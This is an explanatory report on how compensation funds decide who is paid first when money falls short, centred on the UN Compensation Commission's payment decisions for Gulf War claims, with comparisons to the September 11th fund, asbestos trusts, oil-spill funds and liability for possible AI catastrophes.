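# Who is paid first when a compensation fund falls short: priority and pro-rata rules, from the UN Compensation Commission to AI catastrophes

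## What does a payment rule decide when a fund cannot pay everyone?

A compensation fund is a pool of money from which an administrator pays the victims of a shared harm, such as an oil spill, a war, a terrorist attack or an industrial disease. The victims may be people, firms or governments. Legislatures and treaties create some of these funds, and courts create others from a bankrupt company's remaining assets.

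Many compensation funds hold less money than they need to pay every valid claim. A payment rule decides which claimants bear the shortfall. Under such a rule, the administrator might pay some people in full and others nothing, pay everyone the same fraction, or make some people wait. The rule adds no money to the fund, so whatever one claimant gains from it, another with an equally valid claim loses.

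### How a shortfall arises

Sometimes money falls short because the law caps what the responsible party has to pay, and oil spills are the standard example. According to the IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, a shipowner is liable without proof of fault but can normally limit that liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage. When this is too little, the 1992 Fund makes up the difference, up to a limit. The convention text in *Overall Limit on Liability of Fund* originally capped the combined payments from the shipowner and the Fund at 135 million units of account per incident (an international unit based on a basket of currencies). States have since raised the cap, but losses from a bad enough spill can still exceed it, however rich the shipowner is.

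In other cases the payer is insolvent. Johns-Manville, an American asbestos manufacturer, went bankrupt because of claims by workers its products had made ill. Most of its assets went to a trust for the victims, and the company was released from its liability (U.S. District Court, *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation*, 1995). Such trusts became common. GAO (2011), the audit office of the US Congress, counted 60 asbestos trusts established since 1988, with about $37 billion in total assets. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it is liable for. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, applies the term to the companies building the most advanced AI systems, since no single one of them could cover the damage from a large enough catastrophe and the victims would bear the rest.

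A fund can also run short because its income arrives over years. Congress created the United States Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund in 2015 with about $1 billion. Its later appropriations were for one-time catch-up payments to certain groups of victims, and the fund's regular rounds depend largely on the proceeds of federal prosecutions and enforcement actions. The sixth regular round, announced in January 2026, was the fund's largest round ever, at $2.825 billion for nearly 22,000 people. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Distribution of Over $2.8 Billion to Compensate Victims* (2026) described the money as insufficient to pay the claims in full.

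A fund that falls short may eventually receive enough to pay everyone. The UN Compensation Commission, which handled claims from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, paid every award in full, but it made the last payment only in January 2022 (Bettauer 2022, *Introductory Note to Governing Council Decision 277*). Claimants at the back of the queue wait years longer if the money comes, and lose their awards if it never does.

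Finally, there may be more claims than anyone expected. The planners of the Manville trust estimated in 1986 that it would receive 83,000 to 100,000 claims in total. By 1995 it had received about 240,000, and the court expected hundreds of thousands more. Projections went wrong faster at the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, which pays people injured or made ill by the 2001 attacks and their toxic dust. *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya Testifies* reports that in February 2018 the fund projected it would spend $7.295 billion, just under its appropriation of $7.375 billion, and that a year later the projection was $11.991 billion. Cancer claims and claims on behalf of the dead, which tend to receive the largest awards, had both risen sharply.

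Congress removed that shortfall within months. The fund's *Notice Of Inquiry And Determination Of Funding Insufficiency* (2019) records a new law that appropriated whatever sums were necessary to pay all approved claims and kept the fund open to new ones until 2090. According to the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the fund awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 claimants between its reopening in 2011 and the end of 2025. A legislature can sometimes end a shortfall by providing more money, but victims of a bankrupt company usually have no one to make up the difference.

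### Award, examination and payment

When people discuss who "comes first," they often conflate three decisions: how much the fund owes each claimant, the order in which its staff examine claims, and the order and proportion in which it pays them.

An award is the sum that a claims body has decided a claimant should get, whether or not anyone has paid it. The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Explanation of First Payments* (2013) shows how much smaller a payment can be than the award. Congress had given the fund $2.775 billion but let it spend only $875 million in the first five years. After setting aside $80 million for administration, the fund had $795 million for claimants. It estimated that total awards would come to about $8.5 billion, less some $580 million for an expected offset. The $795 million was 10% of the remaining $7.94 billion, so a claimant with an award of $100,000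 would get a first payment of $10,000. The award stayed at $100,000, and the other $90,000 had to wait until more money was available.

The order of examination is an administrative matter. In 2019 the same fund examined claims in the order they arrived, and an average claim took 16 to 18 months from filing to decision. People with a terminal illness or in severe financial hardship could skip the line and be paid in as little as three weeks. Moving their claims forward need not change the share of each award the fund pays, as long as there is money left when it reaches the slower claims.

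If a fund pays every award in full as soon as it is ready, it pays claimants in the order it examines their claims, and anyone whose claim comes up after the money runs out gets nothing. The governing body of the UN Compensation Commission anticipated this problem. In *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanism* (1994), it undertook to treat similar claimants equally, as far as feasible, "regardless of the chronological order in which their claims are decided".

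In practice the decisions still leak into one another. When the September 11th fund ran short in 2019, Bhattacharyya cut every award not yet decided, by 50% if the claimant had submitted the claim for compensation review by February 1 of that year and by 70% if it came later. The filing date, which until then had fixed only a place in the line, now also affected the amount. (People with earlier decisions had received full awards.)

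The fund must subtract certain benefits that a claimant has received elsewhere, such as disability payments, and by law it could not reduce those deductions. It therefore applied the percentage cut to the calculated loss first and subtracted the benefits afterwards. Before the cut, a claimant with a loss of $200,000 and other benefits of $80,000 would have been awarded $120,000. Halving the loss and then subtracting the benefits leaves $20,000, whereas subtracting first and then halving would have left $60,000. With the 70% cut, this claimant gets nothing. The effect of a 50% reduction therefore depends on whether it applies to the loss, the award or the payment.

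### The basic tools

Most payment rules combine a handful of devices:

- First come, first served: the fund pays each award in full as it falls due, until the money runs out.
- Priority by class: the fund pays one class of claim, such as deaths and injuries, before another.
- Pro-rata reduction: the fund pays every claimant in a class the same percentage of the award.
- Equal instalments: the fund pays every claimant the same fixed sum, or the whole award if that is smaller, and repeats the round when more money comes in.
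- Reserves: the fund holds back money for claims that people have not yet made or that it has not yet decided.

In the Manville litigation, the trust's projections illustrate the case against first come, first served. Under the old procedure, the trust paid 100% of each claim's settled value, roughly as cases came up for trial. Its assets would have run out in 2000, after it had paid 71,641 of 503,921 claims. Under the proposed settlement, it would pay 10% at first and 13.6% from 1998, and the money would last until 2049 and reach every claim. The trust would also take claims in order of arrival instead of order of trial, but later claimants would still be paid. The trust made these projections and was a party to the settlement, but the U.S. District Court found the assumptions supportable and approved the equal percentage.

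Bhattacharyya rejected "pay until it runs out" for a similar reason: severely ill people who had not yet filed would have received nothing. She also rejected cutting only the largest awards, because those belonged to people too sick to work. She chose a percentage cut across the board and kept a contingency reserve.

*Payments out of the Fund*, part of a British compensation order, applies a pro-rata reduction by giving each claimant a fraction of the fund equal to that claimant's fraction of all assessed claims, but never more than the assessed loss. If the fund has E to distribute, the awards total C and one claimant's award is a, the payment is a × E/C, or the full award a when E is larger than C. The ratio E/C is the payment percentage.

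While claims are still coming in, nobody knows C, so a fund has to use a provisional figure. The oil-spill funds call theirs the "level of payments". The IOPC Funds' *Decision ID 003268* records a case from the early 1990s in which the executive committee capped payments at 30–40% of approved amounts. The director then limited them to 25% for the time being, so that the money would cover everyone with a claim in court equally.

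Legislators mix these tools. Under the New York State Senate's *Awards exceeding current balance*, a section of the state's oil-spill law, claimants get a prorated payment at once and then a share of the fund's later revenue until they are paid in full. The administrator may also give priority to cases of extreme hardship. Canada has no standing priority rules for nuclear accidents, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2026), its government could send all claims from a major accident to a tribunal and then make regulations that rank classes of damage, reduce awards pro rata within a class, or set a maximum for a whole class.

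Some claimants can also choose to be paid later. The IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2014) lists "standing last in the queue" among the measures open to a government after a spill, meaning that the government promises to take no payment until other claimants have been paid. The same guidance covers subrogated claims, which arise when a state or an insurer has already paid a victim and takes over the victim's right to claim from the fund. Paying such a claim early gives money to a body that could afford to pay the victim first and wait for reimbursement, while others may still be waiting for their first payment.

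### Two rules for the same $10 billion

A hypothetical fund holds $10 billion and faces $40 billion in valid claims. The claimants are 100,000 injured people with awards of $50,000 each, 5,000 firms with $3 million each, and 10 governments with $2 billion each. Every award is final and all the money is in hand, so the only decision left is how to divide it.

| Class | Total awards | Everyone pro rata | Injured people first |
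|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 injured people | $5 billion | 25%, or $12,500 each | 100%, or $50,000 each |
| 5,000 firms | $15 billion | 25%, or $750,000 each | 14.3%, or about $429,000 each |
| 10 governments | $20 billion | 25%, or $500 million each | 14.3%, or about $286 million each |

The pro-rata column is $10 billion divided by $40 billion, or 25%. In the last column, the fund first spends $5 billion on the injured. That leaves $5 billion for the remaining $35 billion of awards, enough to cover about 14.3% of them.

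An injured person receives four times as much under the second rule, and everyone else gives up less than 11 percentage points. For a firm, that means receiving 14.3% of its claim instead of 25%, or about 43% less money. The second rule moves $3.75 billion to the injured, about $1.6 billion of it from the firms and $2.1 billion from the governments.

The price is this low because the injured, who make up 95% of the claimants, hold only an eighth of the claims by value. If P is the total of the class that goes first, and the fund can cover it, the others lose

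P × (C − E) / (C × (C − P))

of their awards. Here that is 5 × 30 / (40 × 35), or 10.7%. With 20,000 injured people instead of 100,000, the loss to the others would be about 2 percentage points. With 200,000, the injured would hold $10 billion in awards and take the entire fund, and the firms and governments would drop from 22% to nothing. The individual claims are just as small in that version, so a rule that favours "small claims" may still be very expensive for everyone else. Putting the governments first in the original example would have a similar effect: ten claimants would take all the money and still receive only half of what the fund owes them.

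Even when no class is paid first, the size of a class can affect how much its members receive. Since 2019 the terrorism fund has had to split each round equally between claimants connected with September 11th and all others. Graue, Mears and Milner (2026) calculated the effect in *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*, which they prepared unpaid for three September 11th widows who object to the split. In the sixth round each half came to about $1.4 billion. The September 11th group had $86.3 billion in eligible claims and received 1.6% of that amount, while the other group had $26.9 billion and received 5.2%. A single pool would have paid everyone about 2.5% of their claims.

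## In what order did the UN Compensation Commission pay its claimants?

The UN Compensation Commission used most of these tools at some point. The Security Council created it in 1991 and held Iraq liable for any direct loss its invasion of Kuwait caused foreign governments, nationals and companies. That liability extended to environmental damage (UN Compensation Commission, 2022). The money came from a share of Iraq's oil exports, which the Security Council first set at 30%, then lowered to 25% in December 2000 and to 5% in May 2003 (dates from the UN Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund*).

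The Commission's Governing Council, which had the same member states as the Security Council, set the order of payment. It expected from the start that awards would far exceed the money on hand at any given time. In 1991 it planned to pay governments pro rata as funds came in, according to Owen's *Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (1998). By 1994 the Council had decided instead to pay fixed dollar amounts per award, starting with small claims.

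### The six categories

Governments and international organisations filed more than 2.6 million claims, nearly all on behalf of individuals, for a total of over $340 billion. The Council sorted the claims into six categories. Wooldridge and Elias (2003), who both worked for the Commission, describe these categories in *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission*.

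| Category | Claimants | Claims (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Individuals who had to leave Iraq or Kuwait | 920,000 |
| B | Individuals with a serious injury, or whose spouse, child or parent died | 6,000 |
| C | Individuals with losses of up to $100,000 | 1.7 million |
| D | Individuals with losses above $100,000 | 13,000 |
| E | Companies, including public-sector enterprises | 5,900 |
| F | Governments and international organisations | 600 |

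Categories A, B and C held more than 99% of the claims but, at about $12.6 billion, less than 4% of the money claimed.

The Council fixed the sums for categories A and B in advance, so claimants didn't have to prove the size of their losses. In category A, a person who had fled could claim $2,500 and a family $5,000, or $8,000 if the family agreed to file no other individual claim. Category B offered $2,500 for a serious injury or a death, and up to $10,000 for a family. These sums were not meant to value an injury, and someone whose injury had cost more could treat the $2,500 as interim relief and claim the rest in category C or D, with more evidence.

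### Why the small claims went first

The Council gave its reasons in its first decision, the UN Compensation Commission's *Criteria for Expedited Processing of Urgent Claims* (1991). It considered these claims the most urgent and expected simple procedures to give a great many people "prompt compensation in full". People with larger or more complicated losses would at least get substantial interim relief.

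Wooldridge and Elias quote a fuller explanation by Carlos Alzamora, the Commission's executive secretary. More than a million people, mostly workers from countries such as Egypt, Pakistan, India and the Philippines, had left in a hurry and lost their belongings, savings and jobs. Their return worsened economic and social problems at home. Alzamora wrote that the fixed sums might seem very small to Western eyes but could make all the difference to someone starting again from nothing in a small town in Sri Lanka or Bangladesh. His argument was based on how much the money would help the person who received it. He didn't claim that the workers had a better legal right than the companies, to which Iraq was just as liable.

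The designers also had in mind the recent, disappointing record of the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, formed in 1981. It had started with large institutional claims, and ten years later it had paid out $5 billion but still had many claims outstanding. Owen reports that whom to pay first was nonetheless contentious from the Council's first session, and some critics later objected that the chosen order delayed claims for much of Kuwait's damage.

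It helped that the small claims were comparatively easy to decide. In categories A and B, claimants needed only simple proof of a departure, injury or death, and its date. In category C, the Commission required less evidence for small claims, and its panels checked samples and used statistical models instead of reading every file. Panels had four months to finish each batch of urgent claims (an "instalment" in the Commission's documents).

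Within category C, though, claims that were easier to process could be decided before more urgent ones. The panel chose the 62,337 claims in the second batch because databases could help resolve them. These claims were for travel costs, clothing, furniture, cars, bank accounts and lost wages. Claims for injury or death needed individual attention and were among those the panel left for later, according to the UN Compensation Commission's *Letter dated 6 June 1996 from the President of the Governing Council* (1996).

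### The payment rules at a glance

Between 1994 and 2009 the Council adopted eight decisions on payment. Most of the dates and totals in the table come from the UN Compensation Commission's *Priority of Payment and Payment Mechanisms* and a UN Geneva press release, *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $248 Million* (2006). The $1.8 billion is the difference between two running totals, and the $32.4 billion is the balance outstanding at the end of 2005, which the Commission eventually paid in full.

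| Decision | Payments made | Amount per award | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (1994) | June 1994 to 1999 | Up to $2,500, but category B in full | A, B, C | $3.25 billion to about 1.5 million people |
| 73 (1999) | September 1999 to September 2000 | Up to $25,000, then up to $75,000 | A, C, D, E, F | About $5.1 billion to almost 900,000 claimants |
| 100 (2000, revised 2002) | October 2000 to spring 2003 | Up to $5 million including earlier payments, then rounds of up to $10 million | D, E, F | $9.2 billion to 7,921 claimants |
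| 197 (2003) and 227 (2004) | Mid-2003 to mid-2005 | Rounds of up to $100,000, within $200 million a quarter | All categories, for awards approved from June 2003 | About $1.8 billion |
| 253 (2005) | October 2005 | Rounds of up to $100,000, with no quarterly limit | As under 197 and 227 | About $655 million |
| 256 (2005) | 2006 to 2009 | Rounds of up to $2 million | Remaining awards in D, E and F | $32.4 billion, together with decision 267 |
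| 267 (2009) | Late 2009 to January 2022 | Rounds of up to $10 million | The last nine awards | Included above |

The Commission paid this money to governments and international organisations, which had to pass it on to claimants. For awards in categories A, B and C, they could keep a handling fee of at most 1.5%. A government that could not find a claimant within twelve months had to return the money, and the Commission held it until the claimant was located. If a government failed to report on its payments, or kept undistributed money too long, the Commission suspended further transfers to it.

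### Decision 17: $2,500 each

The fund was nearly empty when the Governing Council adopted decision 17 in March 1994. The United Nations' *Letter dated 28 April 1994 from the Secretary-General* (1994) told the Security Council that the Commission could pay about $4 million in awards expected that May but had no money for the next group, worth over $200 million.

The decision treats claimants within each category equally, no matter when the UN Compensation Commission decides their claims, and gives categories A, B and C priority over all others in processing and payment. The Commission then gave each successful claimant in those three categories $2,500, or the whole award if it was smaller. Claimants in D, E and F would receive nothing until all of them had received this payment.

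Paragraph 6 of the decision provided for a later "allocation stage", in which claimants could receive more of what the Commission owed them. Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Multi-Category Claims* (1994), families awarded $5,000 in category A would receive $2,500 at the start and the other $2,500 in the allocation stage. The Council never reached that stage under the original rule, and later wrote new rules that applied "notwithstanding paragraph 6".

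The Commission treated category B more generously. Iraq had not yet paid any money, so the Commission's staff asked to pay these claimants from a large part of its operating budget, and the Council agreed. All successful category B claimants had received their full awards by the end of 1996. The Commission could afford this because there were only about 6,000 claims, totaling some $21 million, but the staff nearly ran out of operating money later in 1996.

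Claimants in categories A and C had to wait for oil revenue. Iraq had turned down the first two UN schemes for selling oil, and exports under the Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil mainly to buy humanitarian goods, began only in December 1996. The UN Compensation Commission (1994) approved the first batch of category A, 53,845 claims with awards totalling $185.5 million, for payment "when funds become available". In June 1996 the Commission still needed $142 million to pay the first $2,500 on claims in the opening batches of A and C. Although the priority rule put these claimants ahead of companies, there was hardly any money to pay them for more than two years.

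At that point the rule was not yet delaying payments to companies and governments either, because the Commission had only begun preparing the first batches of their claims. According to its list of decisions, the Commission approved a claim for the cost of extinguishing Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1996 and the first batches from governments and large individual claimants in 1997 and 1998. These claimants then had awards but could not expect a payment until the $2,500 round ended in 1999.

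### Decision 73: small awards in full

The Council next wanted to pay categories A and C completely by the end of 2002, and to give D, E and F "meaningful compensation" as early as possible. The UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (1999) therefore set the same payment limits for awards in every category. Each award received up to $25,000, and after all approved awards had been through that round, each received up to $75,000 more.

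This formally ended the strict priority of small claims, since a multinational company now received the same $25,000 as a driver who had lost a truck. In practice, the payments still favored category C, where awards were capped at $100,000. The two rounds plus the earlier $2,500 came to $102,500, enough to pay every award in the category in full. A company still owed tens of millions of dollars received only a small fraction of that from the same rounds.

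The concession to large claimants was also cheap. The Commission had paid 1,498,119 people by the end of the $2,500 round and 1,503,207 claimants by the end of decision 73, a difference of about 5,000. If those newcomers were the claimants in D, E and F, their payments of up to $100,000 each came to at most about $0.5 billion, or a tenth of what the Commission paid under decision 73. Most of the rest finished off categories A and C, which the Council did by September 2000, more than two years before its target. (Late claims, and people whom nobody had yet located, were the exceptions.)

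Within each category, the Commission paid batches in the order the Council had approved them, though it could pay several at once. If a payment left $1,000 or less owing on an award, the Commission could pay that remainder too, which saved many small transfers. For example, a claimant with a $28,200 award in category C had $700 left to receive after the first of the two rounds brought the total paid to $27,500, and the Commission could pay that $700 in the same round.

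### Decision 100: millions for companies and governments

After the small awards were paid, the Council moved to much larger payments. Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the priority of payment and payment mechanism* (2002), the revised text of decision 100, each claimant in categories D, E and F first received enough to bring the total paid to $5 million, or the full award if that was less. Further rounds of up to $10 million followed, with payments every three months.

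The Commission paid those rounds in order of approval, except that the first payment on a new award came before any further payment on an old one. A company whose claim the Council approved in 2002 would get its $5 million before a company approved in 2000 could get another $10 million. But after that first payment, late claimants again had to wait in order of approval, and nothing required the Commission to let them catch up with claimants who had already received $15 million or $25 million.

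Environmental monitoring and assessment claims had priority in both the first payment and the later rounds. In June 2001 the Commission awarded Iran, Jordan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia a total of about $243 million for such work (UN Compensation Commission, 2001), and the Council ordered payment under this priority. The Council had referred to the "special circumstances" of these claims without explaining them. Presumably the studies had to come first because nobody could value the lasting damage without them.

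### Two awards, step by step

Suppose a person has a category C award of $80,000 and a company has a category E award of $40 million. Both awards become final early enough for their holders to take part in every step open to them, and oil revenue keeps coming in.

| Step | $80,000 award | $40 million award |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 17 | $2,500 | Nothing |
| Decision 73, first round | $25,000 | $25,000 |
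| Decision 73, second round | $52,500 (paid in full) | $75,000 |
| Decision 100, first payment | | $4.9 million |
| Decision 100, later rounds | | $10 million, $10 million, $10 million and $5 million (paid in full) |

The individual's last payment is $52,500, the balance the Commission still owes. By then, the company has received $100,000, or 0.25% of its award. The company's next payment is $5 million less the $100,000 already paid under decision 73, or $4.9 million. This brings its total to $5 million, or 12.5% of the award. Three more full rounds and a final partial one bring the total to $40 million.

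From decision 73 onwards, both claimants receive payments in the same rounds for as long as both are owed money. Once the rounds add up to a given sum per claimant, every award smaller than that sum has been paid in full and every larger one has received exactly that sum. Economists call this pattern "constrained equal awards". Small awards are paid off first because of their size, so nobody has to classify the individual as needier.

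The company's award also does not shrink while it waits. Each of these rules provides for a fixed payment "or the unpaid principal amount of the award, if less", where the principal is the award without interest. After the second round, the company is still owed $39.9 million. If the fund had stopped receiving oil money in September 2000, the company's award would have remained intact, but only 0.25% of it would have been paid.

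By that date the Commission had paid out $8.4 billion, 16% of the roughly $52.5 billion it eventually awarded. If it had known that total in advance and followed a pro-rata rule, paying every claimant the same percentage of their award, the individual would have received $12,800 by then and the company $6.4 million.

### What changed when the oil money fell

The Commission was still making large payments in April 2003, when it paid out $863.7 million, according to the energy newsletter article *UNCC Pays Out $864Mn, Kuwait Receives $738Mn* (MEES, 2003). A month later the Security Council cut the fund's share of oil revenue from 25% to 5%. The Commission responded in June with decision 197, *Decision concerning a temporary payment mechanism* (2003), which limited payments to $200 million a quarter and returned to small rounds of $100,000.

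Smaller rounds let the Commission pay more claimants at once. With $200 million, it could make a first payment of $100,000 on 2,000 large awards, but a first payment of $5 million on only 40. In October 2003 the Commission paid $196.2 million to 1,395 claimants, according to MEES's *UNCC Pays Out $196Mn For Gulf War Claims* (2003). That averages about $141,000 each, so some of them had already received more than one round.

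A year later the Council found that income was still too low to apply decision 100 and extended the arrangement. The UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the extension of the temporary payment mechanism* (2004), decision 227, contains the strictest equality rule in the series, under which the Commission could not raise the total paid on any award until every other outstanding award had received at least as much. A company that had already received $15 million would have to wait while newer claimants were paid towards that figure in instalments of $100,000.

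This went further than decision 17, which had promised equal treatment only within a category. Equal treatment now applied across all categories, including to a few late claims from individuals. The UN Compensation Commission (2003), for instance, approved three category A awards and nine category C awards from Lebanon, together worth just under $239,000, for payment under decision 197. These claimants no longer had formal priority over companies, but they hardly needed it because awards of up to $100,000 were paid in full in the first round.

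By January 2005, the payment rounds had brought claimants to $1.8 million each, and some to $1.9 million "depending on the order in which they have been approved" (UN Geneva, *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $193.7 Million*, 2005). The order of approval still decided who had to wait when a quarter's money ran out, but it put earlier claimants only $100,000 ahead, whereas under decision 100 they could be tens of millions of dollars ahead.

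The Commission finished examining claims in June 2005, and oil income turned out higher than expected. In September, decision 253 removed the $200 million limit and released the fund's whole balance each quarter. UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $654 Million* (2005) describes the first payment on these terms. After that payment, only 85 awards still had money outstanding, totaling $32.4 billion (UN Compensation Commission, 2005), or an average of about $380 million each.

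Rounds of $100,000 were too small for awards of that size, since one round for all 85 would have paid out only $8.5 million. In December 2005, Decision 256 raised the amount to $2 million. As long as the Commission repeats the rounds until the money runs out, a larger amount mostly saves paperwork. It affects how the money is divided only in the last round, when the claimants paid first can get a little further ahead of the rest.

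However, Decision 256 set a new order of priority. The Council wanted first to pay the remaining individuals in full and bring total payments on every other award up to $65 million, or to the full award if it was smaller. So even if the 2003 cut had come before the last payment to the company with $40 million, the company would have been paid in full by October 2006, when the Commission completed this step.

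The preference for individuals was originally a way to pay urgent claims first, such as those of the workers displaced in 1991, but it later helped people recover very large fortunes. In the April 2006 payment, ten people on Kuwait's list shared $95 million, an average of about $9.5 million each. The Council also made an exception for at least one claim, which Decision 255 expedited, and the United Kingdom received $7.4 million for a company in the same round.

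From then on, the largest awards had the lowest priority. According to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission Pays Out $280 Million* (2007), a claimant with more than $500 million outstanding could get at most $2 million a quarter. At that rate, $500 million would take over 62 years to pay. Claimants with less outstanding received repeated payments of $2 million until the quarter's money ran out. So did claimants in the last three batches of environmental claims, whose awards paid for repairing damage.

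Nine awards still had balances by November 2009, when the Council adopted decision 267, the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the payment mechanism and payment of remaining claims* (2009). The decision raised the payment rounds to $10 million, and the Commission again paid out all the money available each quarter. By 2014, only the Government of Kuwait had an award with a balance (UN Compensation Commission, 2014). It received the final payment in January 2022.

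## What did paying small claims first achieve, and is it being copied for Ukraine?

The UN Compensation Commission received about 2.69 million claims totaling $352.5 billion and awarded $52.4 billion to 1,543,619 claimants, according to its Governing Council's closing decision of February 2022. Awards came to about 15 cents per dollar claimed because panels rejected or reduced claims, not because money ran short, and the Commission paid every award.

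The payment order made the most difference in the first phase. By the end of the $2,500 round in 1999, the Commission had paid $3.25 billion, about 6% of its eventual total. That money went to 1,498,119 people, or 97% of all the claimants who ever won an award. If the Commission had divided it pro rata among all the eventual awards, someone owed $2,500 would have received about $155.

This worked because the awards were so unequal in size. According to Bettauer, the Commission made about 856,000 awards in categories A and B, worth $3.1 billion, and 672,000 in category C, worth $5.2 billion. The other 14,000 or so awards, in categories D, E and F, were worth $44 billion, so about 1% of the successful claims accounted for 84% of the money.

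Category B claimants had received their full awards by the end of 1996, and nearly all category A and C claimants had received theirs by September 2000. Bettauer notes that the last payment, $629 million for Kuwait's state oil company, came only in January 2022.

### Paid before the money fell

That head start mattered once the Security Council cut the fund's share of Iraqi oil revenue in May 2003. The figures below, from the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors to the Security Council* (2005), are for 7 May 2004, about a year after the cut.

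| Category | Awarded | Paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (departure) | $3.19 billion | $3.20 billion | 100% |
| B (death or serious injury) | $13 million | $13 million | 100% |
| C (individuals, up to $100,000) | $5.01 billion | $5.01 billion | 99.9% |
| D (individuals, above $100,000) | $2.51 billion | $2.15 billion | 85% |
| E (companies) | $26.21 billion | $4.87 billion | 19% |
| E and F mixed | $0.31 billion | $0.18 billion | 58% |
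| F (governments and international organisations) | $10.92 billion | $2.97 billion | 27% |
| All | $48.17 billion | $18.40 billion | 38% |

Under a pro-rata rule, every claimant would by that point have received 38% of what the Commission owed them. Instead, claimants in categories A, B and C had received practically all of it, and the others about 25%. The small claimants were 62 percentage points better off, and the large ones 13 points worse off.

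Priority explains only part of the gap. The Commission didn't make $12 billion of its awards until 2002 and 2003, nearly all of them to large claimants, who had therefore only just begun waiting for payment when the income fell. Small claims were also quicker to decide because their procedures were simple. A fund that put small claims first but examined each one like a lawsuit would have paid far fewer of them by 2003.

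### Long waits, even at the front

Individuals still waited years after the occupation of Kuwait ended in early March 1991. The injured and bereaved in category B waited more than three years for their first payment, and most people in categories A and C waited almost six years or longer. A worker who had fled in August 1990 without savings or a job needed the $2,500 right away.

No rule about whom to pay first could have helped while the fund had almost nothing to pay out; only money from another source could have. Bettauer recounts that the Security Council tried to provide some in October 1992, when it ordered that certain Iraqi funds held abroad be transferred to the Compensation Fund. Early in 1994 the fund was still nearly empty.

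A more awkward criticism of paying small claims first is that the size of a claim is a poor guide to how badly someone has suffered. According to the UN Compensation Commission's *Governing Council of United Nations Compensation Commission has concluded its fifty-fifth session* (2005), the Council approved 604 awards in March 2005 in a special batch made up almost entirely of claims over detainees who had died. These awards averaged about $267,000, so they fell into category D with the other large individual losses. Fourteen years after the war, the claimants could expect to be paid $100,000 at a time under the rules then in force.

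The Council partly made up for this in December 2005 by giving the remaining individuals priority over companies and governments. High oil prices had already improved these individuals' prospects. According to the UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors on the implementation of its recommendations* (2005), the secretariat estimated that it could pay all individuals in full in 2006.

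Priority also did not help people who had missed the filing deadline. The March 2005 session dealt with 19,364 late category C claims from the Palestinian Authority. The panel considered only claimants who had not had a full and effective opportunity to file on time, and found 4,724 of them. Of these, 4,417 received awards totaling $70 million.

### The last in line

Large claimants bore the risk that the money would stop. In October 2014, the Council postponed Iraq's deposits because of the country's "extraordinarily difficult security circumstances" and its budget problems, according to the UN Compensation Commission (2017). The suspension lasted more than three years, until the end of 2017, and during that time the Commission paid nothing toward the $4.6 billion still outstanding.

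Iraq's deposits resumed at lower rates than the previous 5% of its oil proceeds. Under the UN Compensation Commission's *Resumption of deposits to the Compensation Fund* (2017), Iraq owed the fund 0.5% in 2018, 1.5% in 2019 and 3% from 2020. Kuwait accepted these percentages, but not Iraq's proposal to move the secretariat's work to New York and release Iraq from its binding obligations under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Kuwait wanted the Commission to stay in place until Iraq had paid everything, and the Council kept it in place.

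By that time the only claimant still waiting was an oil-rich state, which had the money to wait and the diplomatic influence to defend its claim. If a few hundred thousand migrant workers had still been waiting in 2014, they would have had neither. This is probably the best practical argument for the order of payment the Council chose.

It is less convincing for private companies. They shared category E with Kuwait's state enterprises, and some of them must have been much more fragile than a government. For most, however, the wait ended well before 2014. UN Geneva reports that, with the October 2005 payment, every claimant approved since June 2003 for an award of up to $9.5 million had been paid in full. That was still 15 years after the invasion, too late for any firm that had already failed.

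### The interest that nobody received

In decision 16, *Awards of Interest* (1993), the UN Compensation Commission's Council originally promised claimants interest from the date of the loss to the date of payment, at a rate high enough to make up for the loss of use of the money. Claimants would receive the interest after the principal, and the Council left the method of calculating it for "the appropriate time".

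In March 2005, when the Commission had paid about $19 billion of the $52.1 billion awarded so far, the Council decided to pay no interest. In Decision 243, the UN Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning awards of interest* (2005), the Council relied on the wording of the earlier promise, finding that there was no appropriate time to consider the method and that it would take no further action.

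The secretariat told the UN Board of Auditors that neither claimants nor their governments could compel the Council to set a method for awarding interest, and that nobody could appeal. UN lawyers had advised in 2002 that any duty to pay interest would be Iraq's, not the UN's, and that the Security Council's resolutions never definitely stated that the Commission should award it.

This was in effect a cut, and it was largest for those who waited longest. At an illustrative interest rate of 3% a year (the Commission never set one), a $100 payment at the end of 1996 for a $100 loss at the start of 1991 was worth $84 in 1991 terms. The same payment was worth about $75 if made in September 2000, and only $40 if made in January 2022. At that rate, the last $629 million paid to Kuwait was worth about $250 million in 1991 terms.

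Iraq would also have owed about $14 billion in interest by March 2005, assuming a simple rate of 3% on the $33 billion in principal still unpaid.

"Hidden" is only partly fair, because the Council announced its decision in a press release and the original promise had always been vague about the method. But the later statements that all claimants had received full payment are true only of the principal. Dropping the interest also made the real value of each award depend on when it was paid. If claimants earn a proper rate of interest, those at the back of the queue bear a risk and may run short of cash, but they lose no value by waiting.

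### Money that passed through governments

The Commission paid victims through whoever had filed their claims. Ninety-six governments had filed for their people, their companies and themselves, and three international organisations had filed for individuals who had no government to do it. The UN Compensation Commission's *Distribution of Payments and Transparency* (1994), decision 18, allowed each government to set up its own system for passing the money on, normally within six months. As a handling fee, a government could keep at most $37.50 of a $2,500 payment (1.5%), and at most 3% of payments in categories D, E and F.

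The fees were a minor problem compared with the uncertainty over whether claimants received the money. In its audit of 2002 and 2003, the UN Board of Auditors found that the Commission "still had no proper assurance that past payments fully reached the claimants". So the first-phase figure of 1.5 million counts people for whom a government had received money, whether or not it reached them.

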